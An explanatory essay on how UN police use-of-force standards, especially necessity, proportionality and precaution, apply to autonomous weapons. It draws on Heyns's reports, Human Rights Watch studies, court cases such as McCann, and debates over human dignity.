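# Police use-of-force standards and autonomous weapons

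## What do the UN standards require before police may use force?

International human rights law limits when police may use force against a person and how much they may use. The fullest statement of those limits is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), 26 principles that a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. The drafters had human officers in mind. Since 2014, lawyers and campaigners have asked how the same rules apply to weapons that operate without a person in control. The main question is whether a machine may decide to use force on someone whom the police have a duty to protect.

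Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A remote-controlled weapon, such as an armed drone, also has nobody on board, but a distant operator decides every use of force. Either may carry lethal or less-lethal weapons. Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and electric-shock devices, are meant to incapacitate or disperse people without killing them, though they sometimes kill.

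The campaign group Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert (Special Rapporteur) on unlawful killings, brought the police standards into a debate that had mostly concerned war. *Shaking the Foundations*, which Human Rights Watch published in 2014 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life and to a remedy and undermine human dignity. Heyns (2014), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, set out the law on police killings and urged the UN Human Rights Council to keep autonomous weapons on its agenda. A few months later he told the UN General Assembly that he had stopped calling them "lethal" autonomous robots because the word left out less-lethal uses, including those in policing.

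### Where the rules come from

The central treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Its article 6 provides that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life", and the scope of this prohibition depends heavily on the meaning of "arbitrarily". According to Human Rights Watch, some of the drafters wanted to list the permissible killings, but the group decided against a list to stress the prohibition. Heyns takes "arbitrarily" to mean unlawful under international standards. On that reading, police may sometimes kill lawfully, but the state has to show that the killing was lawful.

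The standards are in two documents, the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the Basic Principles. The UN General Assembly (1979) adopted the Code and recommended that governments consider using it. Article 3 allows force "only when strictly necessary" and only as far as an officer's duty requires, and the official commentary describes the use of firearms as "an extreme measure". The Basic Principles followed eleven years later and are much more detailed. Both documents cover everyone who exercises police powers, including soldiers doing police work.

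Both texts are "soft law" rather than treaties, meaning that states have approved them without binding themselves to obey them. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, argued in a 2006 report to the United Nations General Assembly that they still carry weight because police and human rights experts worked them out together and a very large number of states helped develop and adopt them. He conceded that this does not settle their formal status and that some provisions are only guidelines, but said that others, including article 3 of the Code and Principle 9 of the Basic Principles, simply apply rules that already bind states. Casey-Maslen (2016), in *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, went further and treated necessity, proportionality and precaution as general principles of law that bind every state. He also noted that the European and Inter-American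 human rights courts cite the Basic Principles as authoritative.

### The sequence of tests

Heyns arranges the requirements in a sequence, and a killing that fails any one of them is arbitrary.

The UN standards first require a legal basis for force. A domestic law must authorise the force, the public must have access to that law, and the law must itself meet international standards. An officer who kills as domestic law permits therefore lacks a sufficient legal basis if that law doesn't meet international standards. The force must also have a legitimate objective. Police may use force for various policing purposes, such as making an arrest, but they may use lethal force only to save someone from death or serious injury.

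Necessity has three components. Qualitative necessity means officers cannot achieve the objective without potentially lethal force. Quantitative necessity means they use no more force than the objective requires. Temporal necessity means the person poses an immediate threat, and Heyns explains "immediate" as "a matter of seconds, not hours".

Precaution covers what the state does before an officer has to decide whether to use force. Heyns observes that by the time an officer is wondering whether to shoot, it is often too late to rescue the situation. The state must therefore train, equip and command its police to prevent such situations, or to limit the damage as much as possible when they arise. Under Principle 2, governments should provide police with a wide range of weapons, as well as shields, helmets and bullet-proof vests. A state that sends out an officer with only a gun may already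 have breached its duty, because the officer cannot use force by degrees.

Proportionality limits how much force police may use by weighing the interest that force would harm against the interest it would protect. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder, which officers climb as gentler means fail, and proportionality determines how high they may go. If only force above that limit would work, officers must not use it, even if this means failing to achieve their aim. Casey-Maslen describes two common mistakes about proportionality. One is to confuse it with the duty to use the least force that works, which belongs to necessity. The other is to suppose that police may only match the suspect's level of violence.

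Human Rights Watch counts three cumulative tests because it makes last resort a separate requirement between necessity and proportionality, while Heyns treats it as part of necessity. The difference in count matters little, but the group's discussion of proportionality mixes in the question of the minimum force an officer needs, which is the first of the confusions Casey-Maslen describes. The distinction matters for machines because finding the least force that will achieve an aim is a different task from judging how much harm the aim is worth.

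### Principles 4, 5 and 9

Principle 4 of the United Nations text requires officers to use non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use force only if other means fail or offer no promise of success. When force is unavoidable, Principle 5 requires officers to show restraint, act in proportion to the offence and to their objective, keep injury to a minimum, get medical help for anyone hurt, and make sure their relatives or close friends are told.

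These duties apply to tear gas as well as pistols. Heyns warned the UN General Assembly that police might rely on the label "less lethal" and never ask whether they had used the minimum force required.

Principle 9 sets two thresholds for using firearms. Officers may fire at a person to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may also fire to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop that person's escape. In every case, less extreme means must be insufficient. Under a stricter rule, which Heyns calls the "protect life" principle, officers may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable" to save a life. If someone threatens serious injury but not death, as in a violent rape, an officer may therefore fire a shot that might kill, but may not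 shoot with intent to kill.

The UN arrest clause covers a person "presenting such a danger and resisting their authority", but Human Rights Watch quotes it with "or" instead of "and". With "or", police could shoot someone merely for resisting arrest, which would defeat the rest of the principle. The clauses on arrest and escape are also ambiguous because they do not repeat the word "imminent". One could read them as allowing police to shoot a fleeing murderer who will probably kill again next week. Heyns's temporal test would forbid that shot, so his account is arguably stricter here than the UN text.

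Principle 9 mentions only firearms. Heyns extends it, as a matter of common sense, to every weapon designed to kill and likely to do so, including bombs and drone missiles. This is an interpretation, but a persuasive one, since a rule that restricted pistols but not explosives would make little sense. Principle 10 also requires police to give a clear warning before firing, unless a warning would endanger someone or be pointless. Principle 8 allows no exception for public emergencies.

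### The thief who gets away

Suppose an unarmed thief is running off with a stolen phone. The officer has shouted at him to stop, cannot catch him and has no colleague nearby, so only shooting him will prevent his escape. Arresting thieves is a legitimate aim of policing and no gentler way is left, so the shot is necessary in the everyday sense. It is still unlawful because neither the phone nor the arrest is worth a life, which makes the shot disproportionate. Aiming at his legs would not make it lawful, because Heyns treats every use of a firearm against a person as at least potentially lethal.

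Shooting the thief also fails an earlier test in Heyns's full scheme, because the thief threatens nobody and lethal force therefore has no legitimate objective. The tests overlap, and proportionality matters most where a legal system has defined necessity loosely. In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), which Casey-Maslen cites, the European Court of Human Rights likewise held that police may not shoot an escaping suspect who poses no threat to life, even if they lose the chance to arrest him. The officer may still tackle the thief, and could perhaps use a less-lethal device if nothing gentler would work and the risk of serious injury was low.

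Alston's report to the United Nations describes a Nigerian rule, Police Order 237, that only partly addressed necessity and ignored proportionality. It let officers fire if they had no other way to arrest someone suspected of an offence that carried at least seven years in prison. Escaping from custody carried seven years, so an officer could shoot someone who had stolen something of negligible value and then tried to get away. By official figures, Nigerian police had killed 2,402 armed robbers since 2000. Alston thought that many of these deaths were executions that would have failed even the necessity test, but the weak rule gave police the pretext that they were shooting a fleeing robber.

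### Gibraltar, 1988

The law requires precaution largely because of one case. In March 1988, British special forces soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb in place, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. The soldiers fired when they saw hand movements they thought were attempts to detonate it. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

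In *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights judged the soldiers' actions separately from the operation. The test under the European Convention on Human Rights was whether the force was "absolutely necessary". The court found that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to prevent heavy loss of life, so their actions did not in themselves violate the right to life. It reasoned that ruling otherwise would place an unrealistic burden on the state and its officers.

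The operation as a whole violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had also passed on guesses to the soldiers as facts. A bomb-disposal adviser, who was not an expert in explosives or radio communications, looked over the car from outside, thought its aerial was out of place and reported a suspect car bomb, but the soldiers were told there definitely was one. The soldiers had been trained to keep firing until the target was dead. The court said this combination made lethal force "almost unavoidable".

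The vote was ten to nine. All nineteen judges accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest. The nine dissenters thought the majority was judging the planners with hindsight, and that anyone responsible for public safety would have had to assume the worst. Bad planning can make a killing unlawful even when the person who fires is not at fault, and that principle has lasted even though the court divided closely on the facts. Those who design and deploy an autonomous weapon are in much the same position as the planners, because they decide in advance what the machine will treat as a threat and how it will respond.

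### Policing and war

The soldiers in Gibraltar were helping the police make an arrest, and the court held them to the law enforcement standard. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law would also have applied. It governs the conduct of hostilities and generally permits attacks on enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat.

"Proportionality" means something different in policing than in humanitarian law. Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and this test does not consider the life of the fighter under attack. In policing, the suspect's life is the main consideration. Heyns told the United Nations General Assembly that a state's relationship with the people under its protection is very different from its relationship with its enemies in war, and that police have a much stronger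 duty to consider each individual case, including what the person intends. Evidence that a weapon can operate lawfully on a battlefield therefore does little to show that it could do so in policing.

Operating a weapon by remote control does not make the looser rules of armed conflict apply. Heyns wrote that some drone attacks may have taken place outside any armed conflict, and that such attacks almost certainly failed the stricter requirements of human rights law.

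### National laws that fall short

Heyns also reviewed the legislation of 146 countries and concluded that there was "considerable and widespread divergence" between domestic law and the international standards. He did not say how many countries met the standards. Only 25 governments responded to his request for their laws, and he relied on public sources for the rest. He examined only statutes, not practice, court decisions or police orders, so a country with a lax statute may have stricter rules there.

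Some statutes did well, including one that allowed firearms only where strictly necessary to preserve human life. Many others told police to use "all reasonable means necessary" and set no limit on force. Some allowed lethal force based on the sentence for the suspected crime, often ten years or more, which Heyns considered an unreliable guide to whether the person is dangerous. Some permitted lethal force to protect property, and one let an officer use lethal weapons to keep a demonstrator from passing a police barrier.

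An earlier UN survey, *Use and Application of the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials* (1996), shows a similar gap in the rules that 65 states reported. Fifty-nine said that officers could fire at people only on grounds close to those in Principle 9. Yet only 11 ruled out firearms for protecting state property, and 11 allowed intentional lethal use when other means could not secure law and order. These answers are hard to reconcile with Alston's "near universal consensus" on the content of the standards, although a state that falls short of a binding rule is still bound by it.

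A manufacturer could therefore build an autonomous weapon that fired on escaping prisoners or suspected burglars only when a country's police statute allowed it, and the killings could still be arbitrary under the Covenant.

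## Could an autonomous weapon meet the tests of necessity and proportionality?

A manufacturer could disregard lax police statutes and design a weapon to follow the Basic Principles themselves. In 2014 Human Rights Watch considered it "highly unlikely" that any fully autonomous weapon could comply with the tests for lawful force, mainly because it thought machines would lack judgement, compassion and the ability to identify with another person. This was a forecast about technology that, by the group's own account, did not yet exist. For support it cited a 2013 letter in which more than 270 roboticists, AI researchers and other scientists doubted that machines would improve enough. Parts of the forecast now look wrong, but other parts of the argument depend little on the state of technology.

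### Reading a threat

Principle 9 lets police fire only at someone who threatens death or serious injury, so somebody has to judge what that person is about to do. Human Rights Watch accepted that a machine could take account of a visible weapon, as an officer does, but doubted that it could interpret tone of voice, facial expression and body language, whose meaning varies with context. An officer reads such cues partly by relating to the person as a fellow human being, and the group thought it unlikely that anyone could build a machine to do the same. Heyns (2014), in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, more cautiously told the UN General Assembly that "it can be questioned" to what extent autonomous weapons could determine the permissible level of force, given their limited understanding of human intentions, which police must weigh more carefully than soldiers do.

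The argument is weakest where it moves from empathy to accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the successor to the 2014 report, repeats this step when it argues that a system could not predict other people's emotions because it has none itself. But a doctor can recognise an oncoming seizure without ever having had one, and the UN standards require a sound judgement of the threat, however someone reaches it. AI systems can now describe a scene, follow a conversation and comment on a speaker's tone, which they could hardly do in 2014. That doesn't establish that a machine could tell a frightened man from a dangerous one in a dark stairwell within two seconds. The group makes the modest claim that present systems "might miss or misconstrue" important clues.

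People may also behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who doesn't know how to act towards an armed robot might seem threatening without meaning to, and the robot might then use unnecessary force. Human Rights Watch offered no experimental evidence for this, but it is plausible. Better sensors would only partly solve the problem, because the robot's presence would cause the behaviour it has to interpret. Police who sent the robot would share the blame for the apparent threat, much as the planners did in *McCann*.

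### Persuasion, capture and aid

Officers must try non-violent means first, and the Basic Principles stress training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. In 2014 Human Rights Watch saw "little prospect" of a machine intelligent enough to talk someone down, which was fair given the technology of the time. Conversational AI is now an everyday tool that can talk fluently and patiently for hours, so the group should have given more support for its 2025 statement that there is still little prospect of a machine defusing a standoff "as a human could". Its stronger argument, made in 2014, is that a potential attacker would connect more readily with a fellow human than with an inanimate machine. This may well be true of a desperate person with a gun, and AI's fluency in ordinary conversation is not evidence for or against it.

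A more practical problem is that, as Heyns observed, unmanned systems generally do not allow police to capture a person instead of using force. This applies to remote-controlled weapons as much as to autonomous ones. An officer might tackle the fleeing phone thief, while an armed drone can only fire at him or let him go. If police send a drone where officers could have made an arrest, force may seem the last resort only because of the equipment they chose. Heyns's "generally" allows for exceptions, such as a machine that could hold someone safely or one that works alongside officers. In 2014, Human Rights Watch called the prospect of robots that could restrain people or take prisoners "remote", but it dropped the point from its 2025 discussion of last resort.

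Machines can easily give the warning that Principle 10 requires. *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* (Spagnolo, 2017) describes a South Korean military sentry robot on the border with North Korea that can issue spoken warnings and recognise a dropped weapon and raised hands as surrender. It is harder for a machine to detect that a person is deaf, drunk or doesn't speak the language. There would also be fewer grounds for omitting the warning, since there may be no officer whom it could endanger.

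A drone can call an ambulance for someone it has shot, but it cannot press on the wound. The duty to get medical help for the injured therefore does not rule out armed machines, but it limits where police could send them without people close behind.

### How much force

Human Rights Watch argued that designers could never program a robot for every situation, and that the robot would struggle to judge situations they had not foreseen. Officers weigh a person's background, mental state and demands. The group quoted Heyns's view that robots are good with quantities but limited in their ability to make qualitative assessments about human life.

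Modern AI systems learn from examples and can often handle cases that nobody described to them, so the idea of a robot working through a list of programmed situations is dated. The 2025 report accordingly mentions training data as well as programming. But the worry remains in another form, because a system that adapts can also behave in ways its makers did not expect. Heyns (2017) pointed out in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that such weapons may act unpredictably and are to that extent outside human control.

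Proportionality might be easier to build into a machine for lethal force than for tear gas. The protect-life principle is close to a fixed rule, so designers could write it into the machine, and people would have decided in advance what can justify a death. The machine would still have to recognise the threat correctly. Less-lethal force has no such rule. Whether police may use an electric shock to clear a doorway depends on who is standing in it, why they are there and how badly a fall might hurt them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, draws a similar distinction for war, arguing that autonomous weapons could potentially comply with the rules on hostilities, but that people should keep making the decisions that involve complex and often conflicting values.

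Human Rights Watch also argued that compassion restrains officers, and cited research on soldiers' strong resistance to killing. It conceded that human rights law does not require compassion, and claimed only that compassion helps people comply with it. The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears. Officers need restraint partly because fear and anger push them towards violence, and a machine without those emotions might need less restraint. A designer could also make holding fire the default.

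The argument from compassion is much stronger when the order is unlawful. The group noted that even hardened troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to fear such a refusal. Technical progress doesn't answer this objection, because a more reliable machine would be more useful to the ruler unless its designers had also made it refuse unlawful orders and the ruler could not change that.

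### Heyns's conclusion

In 2014 Heyns asked whether remote-controlled weapons should be as readily acceptable in policing as in war. He also called for "serious consideration" of whether unmanned systems, and autonomous weapons in particular, could be lawful police weapons at all, for lethal or less lethal force. He did not say that these weapons were unlawful.

Two years later, Heyns (2016) concluded in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* that fully autonomous weapons, meaning those without meaningful human control, "should have no role to play in law enforcement". He thought the reasons for concern were even stronger in policing than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public that their military counterparts do not, and because decisions about force under human rights law require more personal involvement than decisions in the conduct of hostilities. He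 accepted some automation, arguing that a machine's autonomy can enhance a person's own when that person keeps meaningful control, but that a higher standard of responsibility then applies.

A machine that protected people better than officers do would seem to satisfy the duty to protect the public, so that duty does not settle the question. The answer depends more on why "personal involvement" is required. Heyns's conclusion depends on the state of technology if the reason is that only people judge such situations accurately, but it rests on dignity if people are entitled to a human decision even when a machine would be more accurate. Spagnolo, who draws on Heyns's article, relies on accuracy. In 2017, Spagnolo saw room for debate about whether machines could learn to tell fighters from civilians in war, but thought the police tests more demanding and found it reasonable, "at present", to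 doubt that robots could apply them.

### The case for the machine

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine would not shoot out of fear or anger, and Human Rights Watch accepted that it would feel neither. Heyns added fatigue and revenge in his 2017 article. He was writing about armed conflict, where he considered human compliance with the law "appallingly low" and thought any improvement from technology would be significant.

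He also wrote that machines should be compared with human beings in the same situation, not held to a standard of perfection. He imagined experts looking at the results of attacks and trying to tell which ones a machine had carried out. If machines consistently did as well as people or better, their targeting would count as proper. A similar test for policing would compare the machine with officers as they are, including tired, frightened and badly trained ones. Some would be like the officers in Alston's account of Nigeria, who used a weak rule as a pretext for executions. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2025 that police violate human rights, "sometimes egregiously", but said that people can and do respect others' rights every day, and can face the consequences when they don't. That reply addresses responsibility more than whether machines or officers would kill fewer people unlawfully.

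Supporters of the machine can also base an argument on Principle 9. If a man rushes at an officer with a knife, she may shoot to save her own life. A robot in her place has no life to save, and preventing damage to property cannot justify killing him. If nobody else was in danger, the robot could let him approach, keep talking and wait for help. Some shootings that are lawful for an officer would therefore be unlawful for a robot, and a robot that followed the rule would kill fewer people.

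But this advantage also raises the standard for the robot, which would have to do better than an average officer. Heyns argued that technology that helps states moderate and monitor their use of force brings "heightened responsibility", both in deciding whether and how much force to use and in accounting for it afterwards. Necessity depends on the available alternatives, so if the robot can safely wait before using force, the police must let it wait.

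Nearly all of these benefits come from keeping people out of danger, which a remote-controlled robot also does. Its operator does not need to shoot in self-defence and has less reason to panic. If the robot can wait, the operator has time to decide. A fair comparison must therefore measure the autonomous weapon against a person controlling the same machine from a safe distance, as well as against the officer facing the knife.

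The case for full autonomy is strongest when a remote operator would be too slow or has lost the connection. If a gunman is firing into a classroom and a robot is in the corridor, the threat is obvious, lethal force is lawful, and any delay may lead to more deaths. Intention is usually easier to judge here than in other situations, but the person holding the gun might be a plain-clothes officer or a teacher who has just wrestled it from the attacker. At most, the example justifies using such a machine in rare emergencies, not letting it patrol a street and choose whom to shoot.

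### What an alarm is worth

Human Rights Watch thought that recognising a weapon was the part of an officer's job a machine could share, and companies already sell systems that do this. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, the AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a pupil's empty Doritos bag as a possible firearm. The pupil, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was outside the school after football practice. He told The Banner, a local news outlet, that he had finished the Doritos and put the bag in his pocket. Minutes later, several police officers pointed their guns at him, then handcuffed and searched him.

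School safety officials had quickly determined that there was no weapon, Tsui and Sottile report in CNN's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. TheHub.news' *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student* adds that the security department cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and told the school's resource officer, who called the police.

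Omnilert raised an alarm and people decided how to respond, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The case gives some support to both sides, since human reviewers spotted the mistake but other people then acted as if the alarm were correct. A second check protects someone only if its result must be known before force is used.

An invented example shows why the second check matters. Suppose a system scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are real threats. It detects 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so it flags about 10 real threats and about 1,000 harmless people. An armed machine that acted on the alarm alone would use force against about 100 harmless people for every real threat. Switching to an electric-shock weapon would probably reduce the deaths, but nearly all of the force would still be unnecessary.

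Now add a reviewer who confirms 95% of the real threats. The result depends mainly on how many of the false alarms the reviewer also confirms:

| Basis for acting | Real threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The alarm alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A check that confirms 1% of false alarms | 9.4 | 10 | 48% |
| A check that confirms 20% of false alarms | 9.4 | 200 | 4% |

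The last row shows what might happen if the reviewer looks at the same blurred image as the detector and repeats many of its mistakes. A good check needs fresh evidence, such as another camera angle or an officer's own view. Even after the better check, the people still flagged would include about as many harmless people as threats, so a flag would justify a closer look but not a shot.

The share of correct alarms also depends on the setting. If police already know that one gunman is in a building with 99 other people, about 91% of the same system's alarms will be correct. False alarms are therefore a much stronger objection to machines that scan large crowds for rare dangers than to one that police send to a known attack. In both settings, detecting a gun does not settle whether force is lawful, because the person may be carrying it legally or putting it down, and so threatening nobody.

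### The argument in 2025

*A Hazard to Human Rights*, by Human Rights Watch and its Harvard partners, keeps the 2014 tests and acknowledges newer technology, including video systems that companies say can identify weapons. Its summary states that autonomous weapons' use of force "would be arbitrary and unlawful" and suggests that machines would never match people at some of the necessary tasks. The chapter on the right to life is more cautious, and most of its claims are still that success "seems unlikely" or "appears doubtful". Those claims support a demand that states prove a weapon safe before using it, but not the conclusion that every use would be unlawful.

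The new report also covers peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy, and all three bear on whether a machine could judge a threat correctly.

Necessity and proportionality are particularly hard to judge at a protest. People may push and shove without the assembly becoming violent, and some wear masks or carry mock weapons to make a point. If violent opponents confront a peaceful march, an officer has to work out who attacked and who was defending themselves, and must not treat the whole crowd as violent because a few people are. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could make these distinctions, and argues that fear of such machines might keep people from protesting at all.

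The calculation above assumes that every harmless person is equally likely to set off a false alarm, but the group warns that biased training data could make a system more likely to classify people from racial minorities or people with disabilities as threatening. The error rate could then be low on average but much higher for some of the people police are supposed to protect.

With autonomous weapons, protecting the right to life conflicts with protecting privacy. Spagnolo noted that a machine would need to understand a situation very fully to avoid killing unlawfully, which would involve screening people and places in advance through mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch also expects AI-based weapons to require such surveillance for their training and use, and considers it neither necessary nor proportionate. A police force could thus make its machine better at judging threats by watching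 everyone more closely, including the great majority who will never threaten anyone.

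## Would a machine that met the tests still violate dignity or the right to a remedy?

Even if engineers solved these problems and built a police robot that judged threats as well as the best officers, Heyns would still have rejected it if no person had meaningful control over its use of force. In his 2017 article, he asks both "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" about autonomous weapons. The first question is whether machines can choose targets at least as well as people do, and the answer may change with each new model. The second is whether a machine should have the power of life and death over anyone. Technical progress cannot settle the second question, because it already assumes that the machine picks the right target.

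Campaigners have an obvious reason to prefer this kind of objection, since no invention can refute it. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, urge opponents to stress that only people should make life-and-death decisions, partly because that argument is less open to "technological fixes". This makes the argument useful to a campaign, but it doesn't show that the premises are sound.

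### The argument from dignity

In 2013 Heyns told the United Nations Human Rights Council that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and "internalize" the cost of each life lost, meaning take responsibility for it. A year later Human Rights Watch argued that a machine, being inanimate, could not truly understand the value of a life or what its loss means. With Heyns's 2017 article, these claims form an argument:

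1. Killing a person is acceptable only if someone who grasps what a life is worth has deliberated about it and takes responsibility for it.
2. A machine cannot grasp what a life is worth or take responsibility for ending one.
3. When a fully autonomous weapon selects and kills someone, no person has deliberated about that killing.
4. The killing is therefore unacceptable, even if an officer could lawfully have shot the same person.

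Heyns makes two legal arguments for this conclusion. Following the philosopher Peter Asaro, he argues that people have no authority to use force without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate such authority to a machine, and any resulting death is arbitrary. He also argues that the machine violates its targets' dignity by reducing them to objects for destruction, with no chance of appealing to another person's humanity.

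AI systems can now discuss the value of life at length, but that doesn't show that they understand it. Heyns's second premise also covers more than understanding. He said that machines lack "morality and mortality", and a machine that cannot die has no life of its own to lose.

The third premise is easier to attack, because people program the weapon and send it out. Heyns replies that these people decide in advance and in the abstract, without all the facts of the case in which someone dies. He compares this with a mandatory death penalty, which many lawyers consider a violation of the right to life because the legislature fixes the sentence before any judge looks at the individual. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* also discusses a duty under human rights law to "individuate" the use of force.

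The comparison with mandatory sentencing works well against a crude machine that fires at anyone who crosses a line. It works less well against the capable machine in Heyns's second question, whose decision to fire would depend on the particular man, what he was holding and whether he was backing away. A mandatory sentence is objectionable because it doesn't depend on such facts. If the machine's decision does, the remaining objection is that no person considered them.

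Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that this would violate the passengers' dignity. Heyns finds the same fault in autonomous weapons, since in both cases someone decides beforehand that a category of people may be killed. But under the German law, a human minister would still have made the decision during the emergency. The court also accepted that the state could shoot down a plane carrying only the attackers, and an armed suspect resembles the attackers more than the passengers.

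### The striking miners

In 2014 Heyns told the UN General Assembly that if the authorities sent unmanned systems against miners on strike, people could easily see this as "less than human treatment", even if the weapons were less lethal. This seems degrading because the authorities send machines to deal with people who have a grievance instead of facing them. The wrong cannot be that a machine ended a life without deliberation, because the strikers might suffer nothing worse than stinging eyes, and the example also covers remote-controlled drones, whose operators do deliberate.

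Heyns made a cautious prediction about how people would react, saying that such force was "likely to be seen in many contexts" as an affront to dignity. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes him as saying more strongly that unmanned police force "violates the right to dignity" of the people it is used against. The cautious version is easier to believe, but an affront that depends on perception may fade as machines become familiar.

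It may also matter less to the strikers than Heyns supposed. In 2012 South African police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana, and a survivor might well have preferred a drone with pepper spray to a line of officers with rifles. The example shows that replacing bullets with gas doesn't remove the dignity objection, but it doesn't show that the objection should prevail when the alternative is more dangerous.

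### If the machine saves lives

In 2017, Heyns considered the hardest case for his position, a fully autonomous weapon that clearly makes fewer mistakes than people, and still rejected the weapon. He developed his answer for armed conflict, where most of the lives saved would be those of civilians, so applying it to police requires some care.

Heyns points out that the machine would be better but not perfect, so the choice means weighing everything at stake, including what people think a dignified life requires. Human rights law does not always require the safest option. It forbids torture even when torture might save lives, and it limits mass surveillance even when more of it would expose terrorist plots. Heyns also argues that the machine would still kill some civilians by mistake, perhaps with nobody to hold accountable, and would damage the dignity of the people in whose name it killed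 by taking away their chance to act as moral agents. The choice is therefore not simply between civilians' lives and their enemies' dignity. In his view, the right to life protects a "dignified life", not just biological survival, so counting survivors can't settle the question.

Heyns's comparison with torture shows that some rights hold even when lives are lost as a result, but he has to show separately that the right to a human decision-maker is one of them. Unlike a ban on torture, which protects the prisoner from torture, a ban on autonomous weapons would not protect a gunman from a lawful shot, because an officer could still fire it. The ban would change only who decides, and hostages might die because of that change.

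He also feared that, in the long term, societies whose machines did the killing would have less reason to prevent wars. That concern fits war better than policing, but his demand for attention to the individual applies easily to policing because police already have to give it.

How many lives a ban on fully autonomous robots would sacrifice depends on what police would use instead. Suppose officers in some country wrongly kill 50 people a year, fully autonomous robots would wrongly kill 10, and the same robots would wrongly kill 12 if a remote operator had to approve each shot. A ban would then mean 40 more wrongful deaths a year if police relied on officers, but only two more if they used the remotely operated robots. Those two deaths are the effect of requiring a human decision. The dilemma becomes severe only where a human operator makes the machine much worse, as in the classroom shooting,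 where a delay of seconds could mean more deaths.

Supporters of the dignity argument disagree about whether a machine that met the tests would be acceptable. Heyns argued in 2013 that whether it is wrong for machines to decide whom to kill is "an overriding consideration", so if it is wrong, no level of technical competence can justify it. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) defends human control on grounds of dignity but accepts that other considerations could override it, particularly if the machines dramatically reduced harm. This position is easier to defend, because Heyns's would rule out the machine even if using it would save many hostages.

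### Objections to relying on dignity

Critics say that dignity is too vague to support a ban. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes it as "an integrative and open concept", which means both sides can use it. For example, Koch (2024), in *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, asks whether a precise weapon that killed at once might be an improvement in dignity, since imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and in degrading conditions. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, adds that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, and that opponents need independent evidence of a morally relevant difference between these weapons and others.

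*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that opponents of autonomous weapons have not agreed on a property that is common to all such weapons, unique to them, and always in conflict with dignity. A landmine also kills without anyone deliberating about the victim, and an artillery crew may never learn whom it has killed. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

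People can also kill in ways that are at least as degrading. An officer who shoots a man out of racial hatred understands that he is ending a human life, and that understanding makes the killing worse. The first premise requires deliberation by someone who grasps what a life is worth, but such deliberation doesn't guarantee respect. Most victims would presumably rather survive an encounter with a machine than die after careful human thought. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, argues that the most prominent arguments fail to show that being killed by a non-conscious being necessarily violates dignity.

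Each point has a reply. A reason to ban autonomous weapons need not be unique to them. It may also apply to landmines, and Heyns told the United Nations that this concern was among the reasons states banned landmines. The hateful officer commits a wrong that is defined and punishable in law, whereas the machine would kill without deliberation even when it worked perfectly. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case against the weapons has weaker theoretical foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but considers them strong enough to justify a ban. A preference for survival doesn't show that the manner of death is irrelevant. Heyns notes that international law prohibits certain methods of execution, such as stoning, even where it permits the death penalty.

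Shany and Shereshevsky offer a more specific reply, based on the freedom not to shoot. They cite George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers. The laws of war allowed him to shoot but did not require it. If a machine attacked every lawful target, none would be spared in this way or could hope to be. They admit that a machine that sometimes held back would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

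This argument applies less to lethal force in policing. A police officer could not lawfully have shot Orwell's soldier, because the soldier was threatening nobody at that moment. The law already requires of police most of the restraint that depends on mercy in war, and when shooting a gunman is the only way to save a hostage, sparing him may mean the hostage dies. The freedom to hold back matters more in everyday police work. An officer who could lawfully drag a protester out of a doorway may decide to leave her there, but a machine set to use all the force the law allows would drag her out.

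### Where Heyns draws the line

Heyns did not want to ban all autonomy in weapons, only autonomy without meaningful human control. He thought a weapon under such control raised no special objection, and that there might even be a duty to use it if it chose targets better than people did.

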